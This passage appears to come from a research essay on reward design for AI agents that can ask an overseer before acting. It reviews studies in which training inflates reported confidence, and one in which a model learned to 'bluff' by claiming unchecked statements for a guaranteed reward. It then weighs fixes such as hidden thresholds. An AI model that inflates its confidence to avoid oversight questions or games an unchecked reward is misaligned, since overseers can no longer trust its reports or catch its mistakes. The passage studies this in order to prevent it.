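Hathidara's results show a risk in measuring a model's belief by the probabilities of its words. Before training, these probabilities predicted success better than the reports did. After training, the probabilities were highest on steps from failed attempts, at least in the shopping tasks and the text-based game. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents trained to decide when to use a tool. After training, more of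 their wrong actions came with low uncertainty.

Reinforcement learning can also make agents more careful. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 28,493 attempts by agents that search for information before they answer, and counted an answer as overconfident if the agent had never found clear and sufficient evidence for it. Such answers fell from 63.1% of attempts for the original model to 35.3% for versions trained with reinforcement learning. The share of attempts that found good evidence but gave no answer rose from 3.0% to 8.5%, and a combined measure of error fell only slightly, from 0.329 to 0.309.

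This fits the derivation if searching carried no penalty during the agents' training, because more evidence raised their chance of a reward. Asking a busy overseer is different if the developer penalizes questions. The study measured when the agents answered, not the probabilities they reported, so it doesn't contradict the finding that training for correctness inflates reported probabilities.

### Experiments that vary the penalty

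Few experiments both vary the penalty and measure confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It tested models that could answer or abstain, under a prompt in which a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At a deduction of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Yet the models, most of them from 2025, hardly changed either their reported confidence or how often they abstained. On a very difficult exam, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67% and still answered most questions. The models were not trained on these penalties, so the test shows how they respond to instructions, not how a penalty in training would affect them.

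In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) varied the score penalty for asking an expert. They gave seven open models 2,291 multiple-choice questions under 54 combinations of penalty and expert accuracy, and measured each model's confidence separately. At the highest penalty, even a correct answer from the expert scored less than the model's own wrong answer, but the models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions. In four of the models, introducing a small penalty raised the rate of asking by 12 to 14 percentage points.

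You et al. then fine-tuned three models on decisions about when to ask. The models' losses from bad decisions fell by 59–87% on new questions, but their calibration error changed by no more than 0.034. Training changed how readily they asked but barely changed their confidence. However, the models reported their confidence in response to a separate prompt, and these reports had no effect on whether they asked. The models therefore didn't have the incentive in the derivation, where reporting higher confidence lets a model avoid asking a question.

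A model's readiness to ask can change without any training. In *Nudgeability* (2026), confident or doubtful wording changed how often models delegated a problem, by more than 60 percentage points in the largest cases. These changes had little to do with which problems the models could solve unaided.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a case where a model's reports changed but it retained much of the underlying information. They trained a small model to judge whether a statement followed from a set of rules. The model received a guaranteed reward for claiming that the statement followed, even without a proof. If it claimed the opposite, it received a reward only when a checker accepted its supporting work. When the guaranteed reward was clearly worth more on average, the model learned to claim that nearly every statement followed.

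In ten such runs, a probe fitted before training still ranked true claims above false ones 92–99% of the time. But its scores for false claims had risen, and at its original cutoff it now labelled 55–98% of them as true. Bottman and Oblomkov call this bluffing, because the model still represented the difference between true and false claims. Someone who measured belief by the cutoff could instead say that the model's beliefs had changed. The reward resembles one that omits the harm of wrong deletions, since it gives credit for a claim that nobody checks, but here the model had no one to ask.

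Studies that penalize agents for asking questions during training tend to report results other than confidence. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) subtracted a fixed amount from a simulated robot's reward for each query. The robot learned to pick up a cube every time, using about half as many queries as a robot that always asked. They measured success and queries but not confidence. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewards or penalizes each question to a human and adds a condition that stops agents from succeeding by never asking. Agents trained on database tasks also asked better questions in software engineering tasks, and vice versa.

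The claim that a query penalty inflates reported confidence rests mainly on the derivation. Experiments support parts of it, such as the drift of reported confidence towards 100% when no reward depends on the report. To test the claim directly, researchers could train agents under several query penalties and track their beliefs, reports and query rates together.

### Separating the report from the penalty

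A separate reward term for confidence is not enough to stop an agent from inflating its reports. The agent in the derivation had such a term and still inflated them, because low reports triggered penalized questions. A better arrangement is to score every report, let an outside program decide when to ask, and apply the penalty for asking to that program instead of the agent. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) puts such a program around an agent without changing the agent.

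You et al. tested eight models that could either answer a question or pass it to a stronger model. With the answers held fixed, an outside rule for making that choice earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. The rule did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question. The benefit came from applying the penalties consistently and didn't depend on identifying which answers were wrong.

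An agent that still learns from the results of its actions needs a more carefully designed reward. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes rewarding the actual payoff and adding a forecast score too small to make a worse action attractive. To keep the score that small, the designer has to know the smallest difference in payoff between any two actions. This is a problem on the shared drive, because the difference between asking and deleting shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 0.98.

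Developers could also give the score more weight. At 25 times the weight, a penalty of 0.01 would affect only beliefs between 0.96 and 0.98. But Tan and colleagues' results show what happens if the score outweighs the reward for correct answers. The developer also can't score a report until they learn the right answer, and for folders that the agent deletes without asking, that requires random checks.

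### Hiding the threshold

Keeping a fixed threshold secret won't work for long. Over thousands of training cases, only confidence reports below 0.98 lead to penalties, so training pushes the reports upwards even if nobody tells the agent the threshold.

Varying the threshold from case to case works better. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a report of $q$ triggers a question with probability $1-q$. With a penalty of $\lambda$, an agent whose actual confidence is $p$ then does best to report $p + \lambda/2$, so a penalty of 0.01 raises 0.90 only to 0.905. The range has to be wide, because if the threshold always lies between 0.90 and 1, the same penalty raises 0.90 to 0.95.

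The remaining distortion disappears if training also counts the harm of mistakes. Tan and colleagues consider a quiz where a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above $t$. They prove that averaging this reward over many values of $t$, hidden from the model, makes honest reports of confidence optimal. If $t$ is drawn with probability density proportional to $1-t$, the average is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used, including its calibration term.

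A designer can vary the threshold during training and fix it at 0.98 after deployment. If the agent keeps learning from penalties at that fixed threshold, it will again have an incentive to inflate its expressed confidence.

### Penalizing only needless questions

A developer could penalize a question only if the answer confirms what the agent would have done anyway. But most worthwhile questions get such an answer. At $p = 0.97$ the agent should ask, even though the overseer will say "delete it" 97 times out of 100. The expected penalty is therefore almost as large as before. In the derivation, the lowest belief that the agent reports as 0.98 would rise only from 0.88 to 0.886. The agent would also gain by misstating its original plan, so that the answer seemed to change its mind.

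A better penalty would apply only to questions that the agent could have answered by itself, for instance by reading the drive's records. A reviewer can judge this from the information that was available when the agent asked.

The timing of the penalty may also matter. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model with a reward given only for checked claims, then switched it to a less favourable reward. In three runs, it stayed at least 67% honest. When the same model was trained under the less favourable reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to no more than 47%. By analogy, developers might train an agent to predict the overseer well before penalizing its questions, but this is untested for agents that can ask.
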